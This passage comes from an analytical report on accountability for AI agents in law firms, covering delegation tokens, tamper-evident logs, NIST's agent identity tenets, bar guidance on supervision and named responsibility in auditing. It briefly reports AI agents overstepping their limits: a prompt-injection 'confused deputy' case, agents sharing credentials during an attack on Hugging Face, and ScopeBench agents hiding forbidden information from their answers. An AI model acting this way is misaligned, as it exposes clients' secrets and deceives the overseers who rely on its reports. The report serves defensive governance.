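3. When the search agent calls the retrieval tool, the server issues a third token with one more layer. This token works only at the data room and only for contract 212.
4. The data room checks the signature, expiry time and permission, returns the contract and logs the whole chain.

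| Token holder | Chain in the token | Permission |
|---|---|---|
| Review agent | Partner → review agent | Search and read the data room's contracts; save a table in Alder's folder |
| Search agent | Partner → review agent → search agent | Search and read the data room's contracts |
| Retrieval tool | Partner → review agent → search agent → retrieval tool | Read contract 212 |

Permissions should never grow along the chain. If P₀ is what the partner may do and P₁, P₂ and P₃ are the permissions in the three tokens, the server should issue a token only if P₃ ⊆ P₂ ⊆ P₁ ⊆ P₀. NIST's August post cites Transaction Tokens, an emerging specification meant to carry authority along a chain of calls and narrow it at each delegation.

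The nested record matters because ordinary delegation tokens may cover only one step. NHIMG's *NIST AI agent identity standards are redefining enterprise governance* points out that OAuth's pattern for acting on another's behalf does not fully settle what happens when agent A calls agent B, which then calls agent C. If each token named only the latest caller, the data room would record a retrieval tool acting for a search agent, and an investigator would have to match logs from several systems to trace the request to the partner.

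Carrying the original permissions along the chain also guards against a "confused deputy", a program tricked into using its broad powers on someone else's behalf. Suppose the search agent serves every deal team and uses its own firm-wide access. Text planted in one of the target's contracts could lead Alder's review agent to ask for Birch's board paper, and the search agent would fetch it. If the search agent must instead present a token derived from P₁, which covers only Alder's matter, the document system will refuse the request.

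The chain is easiest to trust when one server issues every token. If an outside vendor runs the search agent, the data room also has to trust the vendor's server, which could omit a link. Agents from different organisations also have to verify each other. In another example from South and colleagues, a hospital's agent submits claims to an insurer's agent. Without checks in both directions, an impostor could submit false claims in the hospital's name, or the insurer's agent might reject genuine ones out of caution.

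### Stolen tokens and altered logs

An ordinary token is a bearer token, so anyone who obtains a copy can use it. During the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents found working credentials and shared access information with one another. A server that checks only whether a credential is genuine cannot detect when the wrong party presents it.

Cloudflare's design guards against token theft through a method called proof of possession. The token contains a fingerprint of the agent's public key, and the agent's software signs each request with the matching private key. NIST recommends one such method, Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, which it expects to mitigate many thefts. But a thief who controls the computer that holds the private key can also sign requests.

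The log also needs protection, especially from the agent whose actions it records. A common method is to include in each entry a hash of the previous one. If eₙ is the nth entry and H is the hash function, the system stores hₙ = H(eₙ, hₙ₋₁). Changing entry 50 therefore changes its hash and every later one. Someone with full control of the log could recalculate all of these hashes, so the firm should regularly send the latest one to a separate system that the log's administrators cannot alter.

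A log with this protection is tamper-evident, meaning that people can still change it but others can detect the change. It does not reveal an action that nobody recorded. Records made by the receiving system, such as the data room, can expose some of those omissions. The agent's own summary is a poor substitute for the log or these records, since some agents in the ScopeBench tests obtained forbidden information and left it out of their answers.

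### NIST's agent identity project

NIST began its project on agent identity in February 2026. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the public basic questions, including what information an agent's identity should contain, whether it should last longer than one task, and how to connect an agent's actions to a person's authorisation. They also asked how to achieve non-repudiation, which means that a person who authorised an action cannot later credibly deny having authorised it.

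The paper drew more than 600 responses, which informed the August post. In that post, NIST argued that organisations were repeating old security mistakes, including shared passwords, keys that never expire and permissions far broader than the job requires. It also warned that an agent running on a lawyer's own computer, under the lawyer's account, can impersonate the lawyer. Many of the technical standards a firm needs to avoid these mistakes already exist.

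*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed on 27 October, with ten tenets for agents in both businesses and consumer services. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the tenets together would do the following:

- give each agent an accountable identity, distinct from the people and systems it works for and traceable to whoever launched it
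- keep its access minimal, temporary and revocable
- bring in a human when the stakes rise
- separate what the agent may do from what it decides to try
- record its actions in a tamper-evident trail that it cannot alter

NIST intends organisations to combine the tenets. Stopping a confused deputy, for example, requires delegation, minimal permissions, a policy kept separate from the agent, and access decisions that follow fixed rules. NIST acknowledges that today's standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet. It plans demonstrations and a practice guide with example systems built from commercial products. A law firm can already question vendors about the tenets, but has reason to be sceptical of any vendor that claims to meet all ten.

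The project has made less progress on agents that cross from one organisation to another. The February paper left external agents from untrusted sources out of the initial work. NIST later decided to cover consumer uses. In these, according to the August post, a business has little or no control over an agent's identity and may struggle to tell it from a person. A court or a seller's data room is in much the same position when dealing with a law firm's agent.

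### Telling outsiders that an agent is acting

Suppose an agent replies from the partner's email address at 2 a.m. and gives the seller another week to answer Alder's questions. The seller's lawyers will assume the partner made the decision. Apparent authority may well bind Alder to the extension, because the firm gave the agent the account. But the seller's lawyers cannot judge how much thought went into the message, and if a reply seemed odd, they would not think to check whether software had sent it.

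When a principal is hidden, agency law makes the agent a party to the contract. This remedy does not help when the agent is the hidden one and is only software.

Disclosure also carries a risk, because an opponent who learns that an agent reads the firm's incoming email learns where to plant instructions. A sensible rule is for the firm to disclose the agent when the agent communicates or files something without a lawyer's review, and to name the responsible lawyer in the same message. If a partner reads, corrects and sends an agent's draft, the letter is the partner's, and the opponent gains little from knowing that an agent wrote the first version. A court may still require more disclosure than this.

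Clients should know more about a firm's agents than opponents do, because the agents handle the clients' secrets. The firm can state in the engagement letter what kinds of work it gives to agents and which actions they never take without a lawyer. Clients can then object before an agent has read anything.

An agent can identify itself to another computer system only if that system allows it. If a court's portal accepts only lawyers' accounts, the agent cannot present its own credential. The firm must either have a lawyer make the filing or record internally that an agent used the lawyer's account.

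### Registering agents as legal objects

A valid token shows that the partner's account authorised the agent, but not that the partner still had the right to do so. If Alder dismisses the firm on Monday and nobody closes the matter until Tuesday, the agent's token will still work in the meantime without Alder's authority. *Law at the Speed of AI* calls this the legal attribution gap. Current protocols can show that an agent had technical permission, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly granted its authority.

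The paper, published in November 2026, proposes the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA). A registry would list each agent as a legal object tied to one or more legal persons, meaning people or companies that the law can hold responsible. "Smart legal instruments", legal terms that software can evaluate, would govern the agent, and the software would apply them as the agent acted. An instrument could also incorporate the legislation and court decisions in force at that moment. It would in effect cap the agent's permissions, much as Cloudflare's design does, but with legal terms as well as technical ones.

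In Alder's purchase, the seller's data room would look up the agent in the registry, find the law firm in the agent's entry and check that the agent's instrument allowed it to read contracts. If Alder dismissed the firm, revoking the instrument would end the agent's authority everywhere that relied on the registry, but someone would still have to record the dismissal.

A law firm could set up its own small register of agents now, recording each agent's owner, matter, permissions and expiry date, and refuse to run any agent not listed. Companies that run data rooms could do the same for visiting agents. These registers would use ordinary identity software, and contracts between the parties could set the legal terms.

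The full public system, which is meant to decide which agents may take part in the economy, is much less feasible. "Read only the files on this matter" is far easier to turn into code than "take reasonable care of the client's interests." Somebody would also have to keep the coded law up to date in every country where the agents acted. Other large gaps remain. The paper lists drafting and people who stay outside the framework among its limits, and a threat model, a basis in legislation and empirical validation among its open questions.

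The number of agents also makes them difficult to register. A registry with one entry per product could not identify which copy acted. Registering every run would mean handling agents that last only seconds, and an outage could stop legitimate work at many firms at once. It would be more practical for a public registry to identify the responsible organisations and for each organisation to keep records of its own runs. Legal regulators already publish similar lists of licensed practitioners.

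### The argument for a named person

The argument from anonymity to named responsibility has five steps:

1. Agents sometimes harm clients or other people.
2. Those people need somebody who can stop the agent, explain what happened and put it right.
3. An agent cannot fill that role, since nobody can discipline it or collect damages from it.
4. If an agent acts anonymously, nobody can connect the harm to a person who could have prevented it.
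5. Each agent should therefore have a named person who answers for it, and a record should connect its actions to that person.

The fourth step is true of individuals but easy to overstate. If an agent leaks Alder's price, Alder can claim against the firm without knowing which agent did it or who started that agent. Anonymity inside the firm mainly prevents the firm from disciplining or repairing the agent, because it may pay compensation and still not know which agent to stop. Anonymity towards outsiders is more serious. If a bidder's unidentified agent copies the seller's trade secrets, the seller may not know whom to sue.

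The conclusion also requires a reason to name an individual when the firm is already liable. One reason is that a firm can act only through people, so someone must be responsible for noticing that an agent has gone wrong. Lawyers' duty to supervise already assumes this. Naming the person in advance also makes it harder for the firm to pick a convenient junior to blame afterwards.

The firm needs traceability to hold that individual to account, because without it the firm would be guessing who could have prevented the harm. But traceability is not sufficient, because a complete record can lead to someone who had no real control. Suppose the partner received 60 permission requests in one day and approved them all. The log would show the partner's approval at every step but provide almost no evidence of judgement. NIST shares Silverlock's concern that people who get too many requests approve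 them without reading them.

A valid identity also doesn't verify the purpose of an action. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports that iProov, an identity company, is concerned about agents that can show a valid login even though nobody has verified the user's specific intent. The partner may have authorised the agent to read contracts without intending it to look for ways to delay the closing.

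A record also helps only if somebody acts on it. METR later established that about 700 agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face, but by then they had gained access to its systems. Traceability leads to accountability only if the named person has the power to stop the agent and the time to review its work, and someone else is willing to examine the record and impose consequences.

### Confidential and discoverable logs

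Lawyers have good reason to dislike detailed logs. In litigation, discovery requires each side to hand over relevant documents, which could include an agent's log. Suppose Alder and the seller have a dispute after the purchase, and the log shows that the agent searched the contracts 40 times for payments to officials. The seller could infer what Alder's lawyers suspected and argue that Alder knew of the risk before it signed. Legal privilege, which protects confidential communications between lawyers and clients, might cover the log, but a firm should not rely on that for records that software creates automatically for security.

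A central log can also undo the separation between matters. Even without any document text, it could show an IT analyst that the firm is advising two rival bidders. The log therefore needs the same ethical walls as the files, and so does any agent that monitors it.

A log without any document text can still cover everything on SC Media's list: who created the agent, what permissions it had, which systems it accessed, what it did, whether it started other agents and when it ended. Replacing sensitive details with hashes does not reliably hide them, because anyone can hash every percentage from 1% to 100% and find the one that matches Birch's liability cap.

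Search terms are harder to handle because they show both what the agent did and what the lawyers were thinking. The firm can keep them in the matter's file and put only a reference in the central log. This limits who sees them inside the firm, but a court could still order their disclosure.

The firm also has a conflict of interest. A log with little detail protects Alder's strategy, but it also hides the firm's mistakes from Alder, so Alder should have a say in what the firm records. Keeping no log would not remove the risk of disclosure, because the data room and the mail server keep their own records. If those records show the partner's account downloading a restricted file, a firm without a log would struggle to prove that an agent did it, or that the partner had told it not to.

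## The named supervising lawyer

A log may link an agent's action to a partner, but it does not determine what the partner is responsible for. Lawyers have several responsibilities for the same piece of work, and some fall mainly on the firm.

### Four responsibilities

Suppose Alder completes its purchase, discovers that the seller concealed a dispute with a major customer, and sues. An agent drafts the claim and cites a case that does not exist. The partner signs it without checking it, and the court dismisses part of the claim.

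The partner had a duty to supervise the work, which meant having someone check the agent's citations. The firm's managers had a duty to make such checks normal practice. The partner and the managers can breach these duties even if no harm follows.

Professional discipline is a regulator's response to misconduct and ranges from a reprimand to the loss of a licence. Most American states discipline only individual lawyers, although New York and New Jersey can also discipline firms. In England and Wales, the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) can act against both individuals and firms.

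Liability to the client usually means paying damages. Alder hired the firm, so it would normally claim against the firm, whose insurer would pay most of any award. The partner may also be personally liable for negligence, but colleagues who had no part in the work usually aren't.

A lawyer who signs a court document certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that it has a proper basis in law and fact. The court can penalise the partner for the invented case even if Alder has lost nothing and never complains.

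| Responsibility | Individual lawyer | Firm |
|---|---|---|
| Supervising the work | Lawyers with direct authority over it | Managers, through policies and training |
| Professional discipline | The usual target | Only in some jurisdictions |
| Liability to the client | For the lawyer's own negligence | Normally pays |
| Signing court documents | Signs and certifies the contents | Often shares any penalty |

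One person can carry all four responsibilities, but a firm may also divide them. A senior associate might supervise the agent day to day while a partner signs the claim and the firm compensates Alder. So a client who is told that a named lawyer "is responsible" for an agent should ask which of the four that lawyer has accepted.

### Model Rules 5.1 and 5.3

Under the ABA's Model Rule 5.1, lawyers who manage a firm must make reasonable efforts to put measures in place that give reasonable assurance that the firm's lawyers follow the conduct rules. A lawyer with direct authority over another must make reasonable efforts to ensure that the other lawyer complies.

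Supervisors are responsible for someone else's breach only if they ordered the conduct, knowingly approved it, or learned of it while they could still have prevented or limited the harm and took no reasonable steps. An agent can disclose a secret in seconds, before any supervisor knows about it, so a disciplinary case against the partner would probably depend on how the partner and the firm had set the agent up.

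Rule 5.3 applies the same scheme to people who are not lawyers, such as paralegals. In 2012 the ABA changed the rule's title from "Responsibilities Regarding Nonlawyer Assistants" to "Responsibilities Regarding Nonlawyer Assistance" and added comments about help from outside the firm, including companies that store client files online. The new title makes it easier to argue that the rule covers software, although the rule still refers to "the person's conduct" and an agent is not a person.

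Formal Opinion 512, the ABA's 2024 guidance on generative AI, applied both rules mainly to the people who use the technology. Managers must set clear policies on permitted uses, and supervisors must make sure that lawyers and staff follow their professional duties when they use AI. The Alabama State Bar's *Artificial Intelligence Use* reports that submitting AI-generated work without independent verification can breach the duties of competence and candour to the court under the opinion.

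That guidance suits a lawyer who asks an AI system for a draft and reads it. In 2026, state bar associations began to address systems that can also send the draft.

### Whether an agent counts as an assistant

The Oregon State Bar's *Chatbots and AI Agent Communications* (2026), Formal Opinion 2026-208, covers systems that talk to potential clients, for example on a firm's website. It links Rule 5.3 to "supervisory responsibilities over third parties providing chatbot services". Lawyers must ensure that a vendor performs competently and protects confidential information, which may mean checking the vendor's references, security policies and contract terms.

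*New Oregon State Bar Opinion on Using AI Agents for Client Intake*, a post on the Washington State Bar's blog, NWSidebar, concludes that Oregon lawyers supervise the service provider and that the agent is not an "assistant" under the rule. This is a fair reading of most of the opinion, but a later passage in the opinion, on agents that act without prompting, cites the same rule as a reason for lawyers to approve "autonomous learning or actions by a chatbot". An Oregon lawyer who vetted the vendor and then ignored the agent would therefore be taking a risk.

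Alabama's bar says that "AI is best understood ethically as a non-lawyer assistant," and that lawyers should supervise it much as they supervise paralegals and law clerks. Under its guidance, the supervising lawyer remains fully responsible for the work no matter who used the AI, including when a paralegal used it and passed on the result.

The State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) relies instead on the duty of competence, which, according to a footnote, "requires a lawyer to supervise technological agents". Under this approach, nobody has to decide whether software is one of the "Assistants" still named in the title of California's Rule 5.3. The duty also applies to lawyers who practise alone and have no staff.

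The New York State Bar Association's House of Delegates approved the *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) on 31 October. One guideline on supervision groups automated systems with nonlawyers and vendors, and a separate guideline covers agentic AI and systems authorised to act. The association is a voluntary body, so its guidelines do not bind lawyers the way the courts' conduct rules do.

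California's approach is the most convincing. A vendor's product might work as promised even though the firm has connected it to the wrong mailbox, and checking the vendor would not reveal that mistake. Comparing an agent to a paralegal is also flawed, because a paralegal may question or refuse a strange instruction, and a lawyer who expects the same from an agent may supervise it too lightly. The duty of competence requires the lawyer to understand how the particular system behaves.

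### Actions that need a lawyer's approval

Oregon's bar gives the example of a firm that tells an AI system to turn a website visitor into a client. The system creates three agents, which gather the visitor's details, draft an engagement letter and enter the information in the firm's records. One of them sends the letter without consulting a lawyer.

In Oregon, whether somebody is a client depends on what that person reasonably believes. The agent may therefore create an engagement before any lawyer has checked for conflicts or agreed to supervise the work. The bar calls it "prudent" for the system to notify "a responsible lawyer" automatically, so the lawyer can review the exchange promptly. In a footnote, the bar adds that trained staff may do the review.

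Alabama's guidance calls for a "documented human review checkpoint" before an agent used on a client's matter takes any action. It also calls for firms to define in writing what an agent may do on its own and to audit its activity logs regularly. These are best practices under existing rules, so departing from one is not automatically misconduct.

The same guidance reproduces ten "commandments" for legal agents by the lawyer Steven Cordero. One is that an agent should accept prompts only from "the attorney". Software would have to enforce this to stop the agent from following instructions in an opponent's email, and Cordero accepts that built-in values alone will not ensure compliance.

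California's guidance is stricter about work that leaves the firm. Agents must not communicate legal advice, or prepare and file pleadings, without "meaningful lawyer supervision and review". A lawyer must review and approve every document before it goes to a court. Automated emails and data transfers that contain client information also require safeguards and human review.

These documents support confining an agent to one engagement more clearly than they support making its authority expire. California tells lawyers to limit an agent's access to the firm's systems and warns about disclosure across matters. Oregon suggests isolating each client's information. But Oregon, Alabama and California do not specify when an agent's authority should end. They ask lawyers to reassess their tools periodically, which would not cancel a credential left over from a closed deal.

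### Implied names

Oregon, Alabama and California all hold lawyers responsible for AI agents. Their guidance implies that an individual is responsible for each agent or matter, but it does not require the firm to name that person.

Oregon's "responsible lawyer" must be a specific person, since the system must send the notice to an address. Alabama calls for records of AI use to include the checks that "the supervising lawyer" made. California's guidance comes closest to requiring a named lawyer, because the client must understand who is giving the legal advice and how the important decisions are made. A firm could hardly meet that duty without identifying at least one lawyer.

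Alabama also suggests an AI compliance coordinator to approve tools, keep logs and answer questions from staff. This gives the firm a single contact, but the coordinator would be a poor substitute for a supervisor on each matter. Someone who approves software for 300 lawyers is unlikely to know whether the agent on Alder's purchase reviewed the right contracts.

New York's guidelines divide these duties by role, with separate guidelines for managers, direct supervisors and subordinate lawyers. This works well when each role clearly belongs to one person. A sole practitioner, for example, supervises every agent in the practice. But on a deal with two partners and several associates, each of them could reasonably assume that someone else was watching the agent.

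### The agent that runs overnight

California has also proposed changes to its binding rules. In August 2025 the California Supreme Court directed the State Bar to consider new comments on AI, including agents that work "without or with minimal human intervention". The State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cover six rules. Under the proposed comment on Rule 5.1, managers should make reasonable efforts to establish AI policies. The comment on Rule 5.3 would require lawyers to instruct and supervise nonlawyer assistants in their use of technology, but neither comment addresses supervision of an agent itself.

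The State Bar revised some of the proposals after a first round of comments and invited further comments until 6 August 2026. Any changes to California's conduct rules need the state Supreme Court's approval. The guidance that discusses agents directly has been in place since the State Bar's trustees approved it in May.

In *California's proposed AI ethics rules have a blind spot for agentic AI*, Stephens (2026) objected that the draft rules never mention agentic AI. Stephens works for Steno, a company that sells services to lawyers. He argued that nobody can tell who the "supervising lawyer" is when a system works by itself, for example by running a data analysis overnight. A lawyer who checks only the finished document may also miss a mistake the agent made along the way, but retracing every step means doing the work again by hand.

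Stephens quoted an earlier version of the comment on competence, which required lawyers to review and verify any output they used. The June version is broader, calling for professional judgment over "all aspects of that use", so his objection still applies. He would accept an exception under which a thorough check of the final output is enough. That exception is too broad for agents that act as well as draft, because the final memo may contain no trace of an email the agent sent while preparing it.

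A partner who leaves an associate drafting at midnight remains responsible for the associate, and should also be responsible for an agent left running overnight. Responsibility is harder to assign when no single lawyer controls the job. An associate might set up a nightly search for a partner, using an agent that the firm's technology committee configured and a scheduler that starts each run. The associate chose the task, the committee chose the permissions, and the partner may not know that the job exists, so if the agent opens the wrong client's file, none of them is clearly responsible.

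In *Supplemental Public Comment on COPRAC's June 2026 Modified AI Rule Proposals*, Morris (2026), a California lawyer commenting in a personal capacity, suggested that important legal judgments stay with "an identifiable lawyer". Individual lawyers could reasonably rely on tools their firm had approved unless they saw warning signs. Managers or a governance body would be responsible for checking the vendor, configuring the tool and monitoring it.

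Dividing responsibility between partners and managers is fair to partners, who often cannot see an agent's settings, let alone change them. But when something goes wrong, the partner can blame the configuration and the managers can blame the partner's instructions. A firm can reduce that risk by recording, before the agent starts, which lawyer supervises its work on the matter and which manager answers for its configuration. Naming a lawyer does not ensure that they can review everything a fast agent does.

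### The signature on a court filing

California already requires at least one attorney of record to sign every pleading "in the attorney's individual name". A new state law, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026, keeps that requirement and bars any citation in a filing that a responsible attorney "has not personally verified", according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026).

The verification requirement covers every citation, including one that an associate found in a book. Mondaq's *California Enacts Rules Governing Lawyers’ Use Of Generative AI* (2026) favours reading "personally verified" to mean that the responsible attorney cannot rely solely on somebody else's check. On that reading, having a second agent check the first agent's citations would not satisfy the law.

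The law requires only that an attorney responsible for the filing verify the citations, so the signer can be someone else. *California's New AI Law* (2026), an article by the American law firm Benesch, recommends designating an attorney to verify the citations in each filing. Firms should record that attorney's name with the signer's. Barring exceptional circumstances, the firm shares responsibility for violations by its partners, associates and employees, so it cannot leave the signer to bear the whole penalty.

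From 1 January 2027, lawyers who use generative AI to assist their practice must also disclose that use to the court for every document they submit. The law does not make clear whether this covers a lawyer who uses AI only to tidy a finished brief.

WilmerHale's *California Adopts Law To Impose New Guardrails On Attorneys And Arbitrators* (2026) connects the new law to *Malkeet Lnu v. Blanche*, in which attorneys filed briefs with nonexistent cases and misattributed quotations. They denied using AI and blamed typographical errors. The federal appeals court sanctioned them for breaking duties that apply however lawyers prepare their filings, and made clear that it was not punishing them for using AI.

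A signature works well because one named person takes responsibility, at a fixed moment, for a document that person can read. But it covers very little of what an agent does. If the agent emailed Alder's draft claim to the seller while preparing it, the signature on the final version would not make anyone answerable for the email.

The new law also prohibits attorneys from delegating "the practice of law" to generative AI. WilmerHale observes that the law does not define delegation. California's guidance gives a more concrete limit by listing acts that need a lawyer's supervision and review.

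### Garfield AI and the English regulator

The SRA announced in May 2025 that it had authorised Garfield.Law, the first firm it had approved to provide legal services through AI. Garfield helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 in the small claims court. Named solicitors are accountable for the firm's standards. The client must approve each step, and the system may not propose case law, which removes one common source of invented citations.

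Garfield's named solicitors answer for the whole service, so it is not a precedent for naming somebody on each claim. That arrangement is reasonable for small debts, where the claims are similar and the system can take only a limited set of steps. It would suit a large firm less well, because a partner who answered for agents in tax disputes, mergers and divorces could not know all of that work.

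Other English firms also name a compliance officer for legal practice. Solicitors Journal's *Generative AI and the Irreducible Duty* reports that the SRA expects this officer to be responsible for regulatory compliance when a firm introduces new technology. Records of approvals, training and risk assessments may help the firm show that it took reasonable care if a client later sues.

In August 2026 the SRA issued a warning notice on the misuse of AI, after 42 reports in the year to July. Mondaq's *Solicitors Regulation Authority Issues A Warning Notice On The Misuse Of AI* reports the regulator's view that AI has no separate legal personality and that the people who use it remain responsible for their work. Mondaq's *AI In Legal Practice* explains that individuals answer for their work and advice, while firms must maintain effective governance, supervision and controls.

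### Mazur and the conduct of litigation

English law gives a stronger reason to identify one lawyer when the work is litigation. The Legal Services Act 2007 makes it a crime to "carry on the conduct of litigation" without authorisation. Law firms have long let unqualified staff run routine cases under a solicitor's supervision.

The *Mazur* case began with a firm's claim for unpaid legal fees, in which an employee who was not authorised to conduct litigation acted for the firm. On 16 September 2025, the High Court held that unauthorised staff could not conduct litigation even under supervision. Foot Anstey's *The Mazur judgment* describes the resulting alarm that ordinary delegation might have been a crime.

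The Court of Appeal reversed that decision on 31 March 2026, as summarised in its *CILEX and others v. Mazur and others* (2026). According to Lockton's *Mazur ruling overturned*, Sir Colin Birss's leading judgment separated the tasks involved in litigation from "carrying on" litigation, which means directing, controlling and taking responsibility for those tasks. An unauthorised employee may perform the tasks if an authorised individual keeps responsibility for them.

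*Mazur decision* (Crowther, Williams and Brain, 2026) quotes the result that "the authorised individual is the person carrying on the conduct of litigation". That individual must keep formal responsibility and the professional duties in section 1(3) of the Act, which include acting in clients' best interests and keeping their affairs confidential. Delegation also requires proper management and what the court called "proper direction", according to Civil Litigation Brief's *Mazur matters 58* (2026).

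The case concerned human staff, so applying it to AI agents is an inference. If a solicitor directs an agent that prepares Alder's claim and takes responsibility for the work, the solicitor appears to be the one carrying on the litigation. If a paralegal starts the agent and no solicitor directs either of them, the paralegal may be carrying on the litigation unlawfully. A firm that uses agents in litigation should therefore be able to name the authorised individual for each case. This goes further than the American guidance, although the court's formulation does not prevent one solicitor from taking responsibility for many cases.

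Opponents may have a financial reason to ask for the supervising lawyer's name. In England, the losing side usually pays much of the winner's legal costs. Bristol Law Society's *Mazur* warns that an opponent may challenge costs for work that a firm delegated without adequate supervision. It adds that the court left the details of appropriate supervision to the regulators, and that firms need evidence of supervision in the meantime. New Law Journal's *Mind your responsibilities post Mazur* (2026) reports that the Law Society, the solicitors' professional body, issued a practice note soon after the judgment.

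### The Law Society's October report

*Agentic AI could become "default doorway" into justice system* (Hilborne, 2026) describes a report published on 5 October 2026, in which the Law Society predicts that agents will identify legal problems before people recognise them and pursue legal processes on people's behalf. An agent that a tenant downloads to claim back a deposit may have no lawyer supervising it. Professional rules cannot require one in that case, because they govern only the people and firms a regulator has licensed.

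*Agentic AI In The Justice System* (2026), the law firm TLT's account of the report, emphasises a change in the Law Society's role from guidance to "boundary-setting", which means deciding what AI may do and where human judgment, oversight and accountability must remain. The report is a foresight exercise and does not change solicitors' duties.

Legal Cheek's *AI is no substitute for junior lawyers, Law Society warns* (2026) reports that, under a separate Law Society practice note on current work, solicitors cannot transfer professional responsibility to AI and must still be able to perform and scrutinise legal work without it. The note is partly about training junior lawyers, but it also affects who can usefully be the named supervisor. A lawyer who has never reviewed a contract without an agent may not notice what the agent missed.

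### Direction by counsel and legal privilege

Naming the lawyer who directs an agent may also help preserve legal privilege. Courts have long extended privilege to some people who help a lawyer give advice, such as an accountant who explains a client's finances. The United States also has a separate work-product doctrine, which protects material prepared for litigation.

*United States v. Heppner*, decided in New York in February 2026, tested how this applies to AI. Bradley Heppner, a defendant in a fraud case, had used a consumer version of Claude to prepare material about his defence, which he then gave to his lawyers. Judge Jed Rakoff held that neither privilege nor the work-product doctrine protected the material, because Claude is not a lawyer, its terms of service gave Heppner no reasonable expectation of confidentiality, and his lawyers had not directed the work.

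The judge left open whether the result would have been different if the lawyers had directed the use of Claude, which might then have functioned much like a professional working as the lawyer's agent, within the protection of the privilege. That remark was not necessary to the decision, and a trial court's ruling does not bind other courts. Morris notes that recent federal decisions have reached different conclusions. The outcomes have depended partly on whether a lawyer directed the use of AI and whether the system was public or had contractual and technical safeguards.

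Suppose Alder's finance director pastes the seller's emails into a free chatbot, asks whether Alder has a good claim and forwards the answer to the partner. A court could well treat the chatbot exchange like Heppner's material. Alder would have a better argument if the partner had assigned the same analysis to an agent in the firm's own protected system. A record made at the start, naming the partner and the legal purpose of the task, would be useful evidence that the partner directed the work. If the firm added the partner's name only after the seller demanded the documents, the evidence would be much weaker.

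A lawyer's direction of the work does not preserve privilege if the information is not kept confidential. The SRA has warned that putting confidential client information into a public AI tool will probably breach confidentiality, and that privilege "may be permanently waived" as a result. A partner who told an agent to use such a tool could lose privilege even while fully in charge of the work.

The seller could also argue that no lawyer directed the agent's work if the agent exceeded its assignment, for example if the partner asked it to analyse the concealed dispute and it investigated Alder's own directors as well. A written assignment would help to show which work the partner had ordered, but it might also show that the partner had not ordered the investigation of the directors.

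## Named responsibility in auditing, tax and engineering

American bar guidance implies that some lawyer is responsible for each agent, but it doesn't require the firm to name that lawyer for the engagement. Auditors, paid tax preparers and engineers already have to put an individual's name on much of their work. Regulators wrote most of those rules for human staff, and some fit AI agents better than others.

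### The engagement partner in an audit

An audit is an independent check of a company's financial statements. If the company's shares trade on an American stock exchange, the accounting firm that audits it must put one person, the engagement partner, in charge of the audit.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for these audits. Under its *AS 1201*, the engagement partner is responsible for the engagement and its performance. Colleagues may help with supervision, but this does not reduce the partner's responsibility. Supervisors must explain to team members what procedures to perform, tell them to report significant problems, and review their work before the firm releases its report. The partner must personally review enough of the file to determine, among other things, that the significant judgments were appropriate and that the evidence supports the conclusions.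 In 2024, the board amended its standards to clarify the partner's duty of care in supervision and review (Federal Register, 2024).

Many other countries use standards from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). Its *International Standard on Auditing 220 (Revised)*, or ISA 220, covers audits of periods beginning on or after 15 December 2022. *Introduction to ISA 220 (Revised)*, from New Zealand's standard setter, XRB, explains that partners must be involved enough to justify taking overall responsibility. Paragraph 29 makes them responsible for directing and supervising the team and reviewing its work, according to XRB's guide to the standard. AuditAssistant's *Quality Standards An Outline of ISA 220 revised* notes that they must also review the financial statements and the auditor's report before dating the report.

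Neither standard treats software as a member of the audit team. AS 1201 does not mention AI, and it bases the extent of supervision partly on each team member's "knowledge, skill, and ability". ISA 220 counts technology among the resources that the partner must judge appropriate for the audit, and it warns about automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's output despite contrary evidence. In practice, a partner would supervise an agent mainly through the auditor who used it.

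AS 1201's rules for audits that involve several firms are the closest match to a delegation chain. The lead auditor must give another firm a written scope of work and review its planned procedures. Afterwards, the other firm must state in writing whether it followed the instructions and, if not, what it did instead. A law firm could require a similar written scope and compliance statement for each agent's assignment. The compliance statement should come from system logs rather than from the agent's own account.

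### Public naming and rotation

Since 2017, US audit firms have had to file a Form AP with the PCAOB for each public company audit, generally within 35 days of the audit report first appearing in an SEC filing. The form gives the engagement partner's name and ten-digit identification number. Anyone can search the forms online and find the partner's other audits. King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin* (2025) reports that George Botic, then the PCAOB's acting chair, cited Form AP as part of the board's work to protect investors. In the UK, the partner signs the audit report by name.

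Each Form AP covers one audit. US rules also require the lead partner to hand over after five consecutive years, so that somebody new looks at the accounts. An agent that kept its memory through the change could pass the old partner's assumptions to the new one. *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), from the UK's Financial Reporting Council, gives an example of this danger in which an auditor uploads last year's memo, parts of which are out of date, and the tool leaves important considerations out of its new work.

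### Audit regulators on AI agents

On 30 March 2026, the FRC announced what it describes as the first guidance from any audit regulator on generative and agentic AI. *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) stated that audit firms and "Responsible Individuals", the people authorised to sign audit reports, remain accountable for audit quality. The FRC expected firms to start using agents in audits after other AI tools, so the guidance was partly about systems that firms had not yet adopted.

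The guidance recommends control points, at which a person reviews intermediate results or authorises the next action. A firm can schedule them after a set amount of time or activity. Fixed rules should define what the system may do, which tools it may use and when it needs permission. The guidance also describes how goals can drift when software repeatedly compresses the original instruction to save space in the model's context, changing its meaning. One remedy is to keep a separate record of the goal.

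American regulators have been slower. In November 2025 Christina Ho, a PCAOB member, said that the board had fallen behind on technology and that firms needed guidance on AI, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Member Urges Agency to Catch Up on AI Advances* (2025). In the PCAOB speech *From One Acorn to a Thousand Forests* (April 2026), Botic asked how much "cognitive work" auditors should delegate to agents. He worried that people would have to review an AI system's work on basic audit procedures they had never performed themselves. By November 2026 the board still had only a plan for staff guidance on auditors' use of what the PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities* calls "super intelligence".

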